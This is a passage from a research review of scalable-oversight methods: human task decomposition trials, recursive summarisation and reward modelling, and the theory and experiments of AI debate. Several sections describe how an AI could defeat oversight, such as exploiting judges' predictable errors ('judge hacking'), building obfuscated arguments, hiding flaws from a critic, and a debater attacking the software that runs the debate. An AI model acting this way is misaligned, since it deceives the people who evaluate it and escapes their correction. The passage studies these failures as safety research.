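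In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people mostly answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. In most sessions, each participant saw a small piece of the problem for about 90 seconds. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they solved only a few of those they tried. In a separate trial, 98 people signed up to work on programming puzzles in relays, each spending ten minutes on a puzzle before passing on their notes. They made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four.

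These trials were weak tests of capability. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone, so Ought could not tell how many of the failures came from splitting the work. Its researchers called the trials exploratory and thought the reading groups could learn to answer their questions reliably with more practice and time. The high overhead does not rule out amplification, which needs only a small gain per round, but it means a lot of work for the human.

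A later trial by Ought (2020) came closer to testing alignment, because some participants had to argue for false claims. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with a tree of subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations to rebut it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

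The researchers analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw a claim without any evidence did no better than chance. With the two-level trees and the best settings for combining judgements, the judges as a group accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 true claims. The researchers chose those settings after seeing the results. With another reasonable choice of settings, the group accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

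For eight of the nine false claims, judges overlooked missing evidence. One argument was meant to show that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world. Its subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. But the reviewer was glad because of the film's artistic treatment of history, and no step gave a different reason. The second expert could not point out this gap because rebuttals had to be quotations, and there was nothing to quote.

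Short quotations also misled judges. A false claim about "high-school activists" rested on two quotations that called the characters "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made clear that they were older, but the evidence was spread over too much text to fit into a short rebuttal. Limiting what judges read might protect them from a long manipulative passage, but here it kept them from seeing the context that would have corrected them.

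### Summarising books from summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried decomposition with a language model and human labellers. A fixed rule cut each novel into short passages. GPT-3 summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had a summary of the whole book. The labellers wrote sample summaries for individual steps in this process and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and the researchers used both to train the model.

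Labellers could do this without reading the books. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same data with whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example. The finished system produced plausible summaries of books with hundreds of thousands of words, but it matched the quality of human summaries for only about 5% of books. It often left out important details or missed the broader context.

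The way the system splits a book may explain some of the omissions. The model sees summaries of earlier passages but nothing from later ones. It might drop a detail from the second chapter that becomes important only in the thirtieth, and no higher level could restore it.

Errors in the lowest-level summaries also changed the task at the levels above. The upper levels were trained on summaries written by one version of the model and then had to work with summaries written by the next. Wu and colleagues expected this mismatch to be worse at higher levels, though they did not measure it systematically. Further training on the lowest level generally improved the summaries one level up.

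Unlike the distilled model in amplification, this system still uses its tree when it writes a summary, so a reader who doubts a fact can trace it down the tree to the original passage. The study is a partial test of alignment, because human preferences defined the goal and the labellers judged parts of a task they could not easily judge as a whole. It did not test whether the labellers would catch a model that deliberately misled them.

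### Earlier models as assistants

Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, which starts by training an agent, A₁, with ordinary human feedback. A₁ then helps the human evaluate A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. If A₂ writes fantasy novels, for example, A₁ could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is narrower than writing a novel, and the process can continue only if the same is true at every stage.

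The main difference from the 2018 version of amplification is that each agent learns to earn a high score instead of imitating its overseer's answers. The agent can therefore become better at the task than the team that judges it, but it can also exploit the team's mistakes, as policies did in the experiments on reward overoptimisation. The evaluation has to cover every aspect that matters. If nobody checks whether the plot makes sense, A₂ may make the plot less coherent to score higher on everything else. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a way to divide up the evaluation and another look for aspects the proposal leaves out.

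They leave open whether errors would accumulate from one agent to the next. Suppose each agent inherits c times the error rate of the previous one and adds 1 percentage point of its own. After ten agents, the error rate is about 2% if c is 0.5, 10% if c is 1, and 26% if c is 1.2. Developers can extend the chain indefinitely with little added error if mistakes shrink as they pass up it, but the chain has a maximum useful length if mistakes grow even slightly.

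Mistakes could cause serious harm even if every assistant is trying to help. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a programme in which AI agents do alignment research and help to estimate whether the next generation of AI is safe. It argues that this could convince researchers that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work.

Recursive reward modelling is robust to relative scale only if an assistant's ability to find flaws keeps up with new models' ability to produce answers whose flaws are hard to find. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured both abilities in models that wrote summaries on a given topic and then criticised them. They trained five models of different capability, each on both tasks, using human examples and labels.

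People found it harder to criticise the more capable models' answers and found flaws in them less often. But the more capable models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own answers, and this ability improved faster than the answers became harder to criticise. Results were less consistent on four artificial tasks, including addition and alphabetical sorting. Saunders and colleagues write that they have no strong reason to think the favourable trend is fundamental.

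The criticisms helped people as well. The researchers asked some labellers to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other labellers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with criticisms from the best model. This experiment is closer to a test of alignment than the algorithmic tasks or the Towers of Hanoi, because someone was trying to mislead the evaluator. But people wrote the misleading summaries, and evaluators still missed more than half of the flaws even with the model's criticisms.

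Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could detect flawed answers with how well they could explain the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap between these abilities narrowed as models became more capable, and concluded that even large models may detect problems that they do not put into words. Written criticisms would not alert a human to those problems.

All the models in this study learned from human examples and labels. In recursive reward modelling, the model that writes the answers would instead be trained by reinforcement learning to get high scores, which could reward it for hiding flaws from its critic. Saunders and colleagues do not know whether the critic would still keep pace with the answering model if both were trained this way.

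## Debate in theory: what the debaters and the judge must be able to do

In debate, two models compete in a game where each can earn reward by exposing flaws that the other hides. Researchers have proved several theorems about this game, each specifying how much computation the debaters and the judge may have. Developers can use these theorems to work out which participant's computation can outgrow the others' before the scheme fails.

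### The rules of the game

Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, with one debater's gain being the other's loss, so neither benefits from covering for its opponent. The debaters choose their own positions, so both may give the same answer, and neither has to defend a false one.

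Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of passports or compare every beach. The exchange ends when one debater expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

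This debate follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. The path is informative if both debaters always choose their strongest reply. Similarly, a novice who cannot evaluate moves in the board game Go can still learn from the final score which of two experts probably played better. Lying should be harder than refuting a lie because the liar has to protect every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to expose only one. Judges therefore have to hold debaters to what they said. If Alice drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii after Bob's reply, she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best choice of the three.

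### The PSPACE result

A computation takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n³. It takes exponential time if the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and give the debaters unlimited computation. A judge working alone can solve the problems in P. A judge who checks an answer from one model can solve those in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Further rounds of argument and reply let the judge solve problems that seem harder still. With polynomially many rounds and perfect play, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

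For example, suppose Alice and Bob debate how many prime numbers there are below 2⁴⁰, which is about 1.1 trillion. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of the counts is wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half in two and states a count for each part, and they continue in the same way. After 40 steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some additions and one primality check instead of about a trillion checks.

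Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has some polynomial-time judge for whom perfect play leads to the right answer, but a human may not be that judge. The theorem also does not establish whether training can find perfect play, or whether debaters who play slightly less than perfectly are still mostly honest.

One untrusted model would be enough if every question were purely mathematical. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check any PSPACE computation by questioning a single prover with unlimited computation. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that such methods need an exact definition of a correct answer. The general theorems fail when the computation has to consult human judgement as a black box, though efficient checking is still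 possible if two provers compete.

### Two capability gaps

Relative scale has two meanings in debate, because the debaters can outgrow the judge and one debater can outgrow the other.

The PSPACE theorem allows the debaters to be far more capable than the judge, provided the judge is good enough. Irving and colleagues infer that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can do, but they do not know whether humans are above that threshold. The Elo estimates, in which debate across a 400-point gap barely beat guessing, are a reason to take this uncertainty seriously.

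The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and are therefore equally strong. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, Alice may be able to tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Developers can have a single model debate itself. They can also measure whether speaking first is an advantage, and correct for it by running each debate a second time with the order reversed.

But two equally able debaters can face tasks of unequal difficulty. In the prime-counting example, Bob has to know which half Alice miscounted, and the obvious way to find out is to count the primes. If Bob cannot count them, he has to guess.

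### Flaws that neither debater can find

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument of 1,000 steps. Exactly one step is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. The judge has time to check only one step. Bob knows that the claim is false, but he has to guess which step to point to, so Alice wins 999 out of 1,000 such debates on average.

The judge cannot solve this by believing Bob when he says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

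*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates obfuscation with a number that is the product of two very large primes. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and asserts that none contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, which Alice does not know either. To say which interval contains a factor, Bob would have to factor the number, and the security of a common encryption method rests on nobody being able to do this efficiently.

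The honest side can therefore lose to an opponent of equal ability, and making both debaters stronger may not help. Suppose Alice needs n² steps to build such an argument and Bob needs 2ⁿ to find the flaw. Bob then needs about 2,600 times as much computation as Alice at n = 20, and about 690 million times as much at n = 40. Obfuscated arguments emerged naturally in Barnes's earlier experiments, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspect that training would tend towards them in some settings.

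Some long arguments are much easier to check than others. If the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument is false only when at least 100 steps are wrong, the judge can check 29 steps at random and have a 95% chance of finding an error if the conclusion is false. If a single error can make the conclusion false, the judge must check 950 steps to have the same chance.

### Writing out the whole argument

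Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 proposal, avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step in a form a human could check. Bob reads the steps and points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any error by checking the steps in turn, which takes about as much work as writing them.

For a task of T steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T. Even unlimited computation does not help the dishonest debater, because a false conclusion requires a false step somewhere in the text. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. For example, developers could train a model that drafts long contracts by showing a human rater a fixed number of sentences.

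Human raters disagree with each other, which makes the game harder to design. In the original debate game, a dishonest debater could choose the random outcomes in a long process so that each step looked plausible but the end result was extremely unlikely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by having Alice state, at each step, the probability that a rater would say yes. The two debaters then jointly generate a random number that neither can control, and it determines which answer they carry forward. Bob can stop the debate at any step and have raters answer the question.

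In one example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and estimates a 75% chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 75%.

The number of human judgements needed depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in the raters' answers. If changing the probability of every answer by a small amount δ can change the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, the number of judgements grows with K². The method therefore saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T, the number of steps in the task. For a task of a million steps, K has to be well below 1,000.

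The number of judgements can be constant and still very large. With the constants printed in the paper and K = 1, the judge collects about 20 million samples after an objection, and Alice's stated probability has to be within 1/600 of the raters' rate, or about 0.17 percentage points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to rely instead on the constants in their computer-checked proof, which differ. The theorem still needs debaters that predict human judgements very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may assume more capability than real systems have. A weaker model that told the truth as well as it could might lose because its predictions were slightly off, so the scheme isn't robust to scaling down.

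The whole argument may also be too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* distinguishes the version of an argument that an AI can check from the version that a human can check, which may be far longer. If the length of the human version grows as the cube of the length of the AI version, an argument that takes 1,000 steps for an AI takes a billion for a human.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

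Prover-estimator debate goes back to exploring one path through the argument, but gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, has to convince the judge, while Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for the answer.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of them being true or false.
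3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They split that subclaim in the same way and continue for a fixed number of levels, until a human can judge the last claim directly.

At each level, Alice earns reward for correctly predicting how Bob's new estimates will disagree with the previous estimate. At the last level, the comparison is with the human's judgement.

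Suppose that Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, that exactly one is wrong, and that neither debater can tell which. Bob says that one of the ten is certainly wrong and that each is equally likely to be it. He thus rejects the whole claim while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Bob has beaten the obfuscated argument without finding the wrong subclaim, because Alice now has to find an error in his probabilities.

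Bob's estimates only need to be computationally indistinguishable from the truth, which means that Alice, with the computation available, cannot on average tell them from the right answers. In the proof, Bob can consult Alice's strategy many times, so Bob can use anything Alice can work out about the subclaims.

An honest prover can beat an estimator that has unlimited computation, whereas an honest estimator needs more computation than a dishonest prover. If each claim is split into q subclaims, the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q). This factor is about 4,000 for four subclaims and a billion for ten, so each claim must be split into only a few subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, to give the estimator the advantage in relative scale.

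The theorem shows only that a good enough Bob exists. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run it on questions whose answers are unknown. Training might find an equally good estimator, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Why the argument has to be stable

A dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a true claim. If the claim needs all ten subclaims to be true, Bob could again estimate that exactly one is wrong. His probability for each subclaim would be only 0.1 too low, but he would be rejecting a correct conclusion.

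The protocol therefore works for an honest prover only if the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, at every split, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose a conclusion rests on four lines of evidence. If it needs all four, one error can overturn it, and ρ is 4. If any three are enough, overturning it takes two errors, and ρ is 2.

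Stability determines how much training the debaters need. With four subclaims at each of ten levels, choosing subclaims at random would lead Bob to a single hidden flaw in about one in a million (4¹⁰) debates. In prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With ten levels and a ρ of 2, that is about 1,000 debates.

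When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true claims as well as false ones. It fails gracefully because the honest estimator's guarantee does not depend on stability. The loss of true claims could still be large in mathematics, where one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as computer-checked proofs and use debate for the rest.

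An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error. The corrected guarantee holds on average over questions, so the judge's reward is related to correctness but may be wrong in an individual debate. The guarantee also assumes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best response.

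A newer protocol removes both of these limitations. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove a worst-case guarantee for the same class of problems. The July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper, which all four of them had also worked on, had suggested that an average-case analysis was necessary. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters in the new game, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. The protocol still requires stable arguments.

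### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect, since human time is scarce. In its protocol, Alice writes down the output of every logic gate in a computation, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a computation with s gates, this takes at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which is 23 for a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

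A judge who inspects a logarithmic number of bits can provably decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of fixed extra information for each input length. The judge cannot use many fewer bits. A judge who inspects k bits, choosing each after seeing the last, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ positions across all possible runs, so if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, k must be at least 20. Allowing the judge to check at random saves at most about three bits.

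The paper's conclusion gives "around 20 queries" for a million-bit input, however complex the problem is. That figure is close to the minimum, and harder problems may need more. If a full check of the debate would take n³ gates, the formula gives a limit of 63 queries. This is still very few, but the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computation. The paper leaves open whether the result holds when debaters have limited resources, and whether debates between real language models follow the same pattern.

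### Judges with predictable errors

All these protocols save human effort by having the judge decide one small question, so the result is very sensitive to errors on that question. Suppose Alice writes an honest argument of 1,000 correct steps, and the judge would wrongly reject 1% of correct steps. If Bob is dishonest and can predict these errors, he will almost certainly find a step to exploit, since the chance that there is none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. A judge who is right 99% of the time on randomly chosen steps could therefore decide nearly every such debate wrongly. Exploiting the judge's errors in this way is called judge hacking, and it is debate's equivalent of reward hacking.

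The 2023 theorem allows raters to vary but does not correct mistakes they make consistently. It defines the right answer as the one a computation reaches by consulting human judgement, so a systematic error in that judgement becomes part of the definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges who are wrong on some subset of questions as an open problem.

One possible remedy is a majority vote among several judges. Irving and colleagues suggested this in 2018 because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Like voting among copies in amplification, it corrects independent errors but not errors that all the judges share, so developers would need judges who make different mistakes.

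Irving and colleagues also proposed giving more weight to better judges, training people to judge, and identifying questions that people cannot judge with confidence. How people judge may matter too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the few judges who looked for inconsistencies were swayed less often by a biased debater.

### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched one in which debate training helps to produce an honest system. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, their argument depends on debate supplying a trustworthy reward, and on further assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

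Convergence means that training gets close enough to the equilibrium described by a theorem. Irving and colleagues describe how it could fail. Both debaters learn to be honest, and because neither lies any more, they forget how to expose lies. One then starts lying again and wins for a while. Developers could also have the debaters play against earlier versions of themselves, but this isn't guaranteed to work.

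Exploration matters because training can reward only what a model tries. If Bob never tries the objection that would expose a certain kind of lie, Alice can keep telling lies of that kind. *Can we trust the judge* reports that Buhl and colleagues suggest keeping Alice fixed for a time while training Bob to find flaws that a human judge might miss.

A safety case also needs assumptions about how people will use the system. The equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate guarantees correct answers on more than 1 − 5ε of questions, where ε is a small error parameter. If ε is 0.001, a system that answers 1,000 questions a day could get up to five wrong. This may be acceptable for routine research but not if one wrong answer could be catastrophic. The guarantee applies only to questions from the training distribution.

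In the 2018 proposal, developers can leave out the debate after training and have the model answer directly. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob keeps checking Alice's work during use, without human feedback, and users trust an answer only if Bob raises no objection. Keeping Bob running takes more computation, but it gives developers a chance to catch errors on unfamiliar questions.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters who follow the rules honestly can still disclose unwanted information through the transcript. The prover-estimator paper raises a related concern that debaters could hide information in their choice of subclaims.

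### Which kinds of scaling the theorems cover

| Result | Honest side | Dishonest side | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPACE theorem | Unlimited computation, perfect play | Unlimited | Polynomial time |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Polynomial, but writes out the whole argument | Unlimited | A number of human judgements that does not grow with the task, if K is constant |
| Prover-estimator debate, honest prover | Can answer every subclaim, and has a stable argument | Unlimited | Judges the last claim |
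| Prover-estimator debate, honest estimator | More computation than the prover | Limited | Judges the last claim |
| Debate query complexity | Unlimited | Unlimited | Inspects a logarithmic number of bits |

All the theorems hold even when the debaters are much more capable than the judge, as long as the judge decides the final small question correctly. Doubly-efficient debate gives the strongest protection against a capability gap between the debaters, but only for arguments short enough to write out. In prover-estimator debate, the protection depends on which side is honest, so developers would have to keep the estimator more capable than the prover as the prover improves.

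For scaling down, prover-estimator debate has the best guarantee, because a prover without a good argument loses. The 2018 proposal relies on the judge to reward debaters who admit ignorance and can justify it. If the judge rewards such admissions too readily, the debaters can win by claiming that nobody can know anything.

None of the theorems covers an AI that becomes capable enough to break the rules. Irving and colleagues consider a case in which one debater, Alice, attacks the software running the debate so that the game is no longer zero-sum and both debaters win forever. The other debater, Bob, could earn reward by exposing the attempt, but only if Bob notices it and the judge responds before the attack succeeds.

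## Debate in experiments: stronger debaters and weaker judges

The debate theorems assume that the judge decides one small question correctly. Real judges, whether people or language models, sometimes get it wrong, so researchers run debates and measure how often the judge reaches the right verdict. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed.

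### Debates about a hidden text

Debate first clearly outperformed consultancy in experiments where the debaters knew something that the judge did not. Julian Michael describes the set-up in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not. Each debater argues for one of two answers to a question about the story, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. The debaters support their answers with quotations that the judge can trust to be genuine.

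In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates of this kind helped both human and model judges, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael then trained a model by having it debate itself, which also raised the judge's accuracy (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). An earlier attempt at training had not raised it significantly. Arnesen and colleagues expect more capable debaters to lead to more accurate verdicts as long as skill at refutation keeps up with general skill at arguing, which is an assumption about the relative scale of two skills in the same model.

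Hiding a text from the judge gives the debaters an advantage in information rather than ability. A debater can fill a gap in the judge's information by quoting the missing passage, but a quotation does not help a judge who has read everything and cannot follow the reasoning. In 2024, Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues tested this harder case by having weaker models judge stronger ones on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see all the material, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy than it did with hidden texts, and it did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. The gains in hidden-text debates are therefore weak evidence about how able a judge must be or how large a capability gap debate can bridge.

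### When a critic helps

Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal looked for a condition that would predict when debate helps a judge who sees everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model (the proposer) solves a problem, and a copy of the same model (the critic) says whether it agrees. Both give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution alone. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a program can check.

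Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct solutions and on incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 41%, because it never catches a wrong solution.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking (consultancy → debate) |
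|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (logic) | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points, not significant | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% → 53% |

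The last column covers correct verdicts. With a simpler judge prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure.

The difference in solving ability does not predict these results. It is about nine percentage points in both the first Qwen pairing and the gpt-oss pairing, yet debate helped in only one of them. Elasky and colleagues propose that for debate to help, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking once it had the critic's claims to read.

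Both parts of the condition failed together, so the experiment cannot show whether one alone would be enough. A good critic may not help a judge that stops checking, and even a careful judge gains little from a critic that knows no more than it does. Five pairings are also very few for establishing a rule.

Where debate worked, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. The judge had in effect acquired the critic's ability to classify solutions, which is useful if the critic is honest. But the critic in this set-up is free to agree with the proposer, so it is closer to a reviewer than an opponent. A critic trained to win might make false objections, and the judge would then need its habit of checking to avoid being misled, as well as to learn from the critic.

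Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Their false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. For developers who want to use the verdicts as rewards, reducing false positives is more valuable than reducing false negatives, because approving a wrong solution teaches the policy to repeat it. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant did not close the gap to debate, so the critic's benefit did not come only from extra computation. Judges gave the same verdict with and without the speeches after the critic's opening statement in 94% to 99% of cases.

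In a later account of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) add a mathematics task and write that debate helps when the judge is above a threshold of capability. This suggests that the result depends on the judge's own ability rather than on the capability gap between critic and judge. The programming results fit either explanation, since the judge that benefited was also the one that solved the most problems alone. Developers need to know which is right, because a better critic would help if the gap were too small but not if the judge were below the threshold.

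All five pairings used a critic and a judge from the same model family. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* points out that such a critic may miss the same errors as the judge. A critic from another family could have a useful advantage over the judge even if it were no more capable overall.

### Human judges and model judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to people and to models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims about little-known developments in science and technology, with the sides assigned in advance. The researchers recruited people so that roughly half began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, a participant might believe that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed, and then read a debate about how the US government regulated them in the 1970s.

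People chose the right claim 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With consultancy, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The study divided its 507 participants among five conditions, so the debate figures come from only some of them.

The 16-point gain is weaker evidence for debate than it looks, because the debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing. If people had changed their minds at random, the group would also have moved towards 50%, but it would not be expected to move beyond that. The best evidence that debate helped is therefore the 7.6 points above 50%. Carro and colleagues also asked people about a related claim that the debate had not covered, and accuracy after the debate was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance.

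People who were more confident after reading a debate were more often right. Among participants who judged alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% of all verdicts were right. Of the 28% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. Developers could therefore train on the confident verdicts and send the others to better judges, although debaters might then learn to make judges confident rather than accurate.

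The model judges showed no consistent pattern. GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse. The accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read both sides, which is no better than guessing. The models also started out more accurate than the people, probably because many of the facts were in their training data. This left less room for debate to raise their accuracy and more room for it to lower it.

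Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the capability gap between debater and judge is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters, and the small open models too weak to evaluate their arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024. But the human judges improved even though their gap with the debaters was presumably the largest, so gap size cannot be the whole explanation. Carro and colleagues call the idea tentative because they never varied the gap while keeping the judge the same.

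Carro and colleagues also tested the majority votes that Irving and colleagues had suggested. When people voted independently in groups, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 65.3%. Panels of models did not improve significantly, and increasing them from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. One would expect this when every judge on the panel is the same model and makes the same errors.

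Asking three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, to reach a consensus through discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, as judges in the minority gave way to the majority whether or not it was right. Discussion among seven judges drawn from different models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but these judges also had different demographic personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity helped.

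### Rhetoric that works for either side

A debater can win by being right or by exploiting the way people judge. Gefei Liu and colleagues tried to separate the two in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had models debate which of two suspects was guilty in short detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias. The rewritten speeches might rely on logical fallacies, use more jargon, run longer, or keep returning to information introduced early on. The side with the rewritten speeches accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

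Each of 369 people judged one debate. The manipulation shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If a shift of that size towards the false side also occurred in Carro's debates, it would be enough to cancel the 7.6-point margin over guessing. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, with the largest for length, but none was statistically significant by itself.

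Liu and colleagues had screened the speeches on six language models and kept only those that swayed at least one model in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The 8.6 points therefore measure manipulation selected for its effect, and ordinary rhetoric may do less. But training would also select for effect, and much more thoroughly. Only one debater used the technique in each debate, so the study doesn't show whether the effects cancel when both use it.

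Knowing about the bias seemed to help. The 30% of people who could identify the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The effect of speaking order is less certain. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the two where it spoke first may simply have been easier.

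These results concern neither the judge's minimum ability nor the capability gap, since Liu and colleagues varied only the rhetoric.

### Letting the debaters agree

A judge who cannot follow an argument might do better if the two models resolved their disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using pairs of models that had given different answers to very hard multiple-choice questions. In the debate version, each model defended its original answer for up to five turns. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the specific point they disagreed about and could adopt each other's answer.

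The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right 62.1% of the time after collaboration and 49.2% after debate. On each test question, exactly one of the two models being judged was right, so picking one of their answers at random would have given 50%. The judges therefore did no better after debate than they would have by picking at random, although they did much better than the 19.6% they scored without help.

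On average, a judge who always trusted the more accurate model in each pair would have beaten the collaborative protocol, because that model alone was right on 64.6% of the questions. Collaboration was slightly better than the more accurate model alone for one pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking (67.6% compared with 64.9%), but clearly worse for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (56.5% compared with 64.4%).

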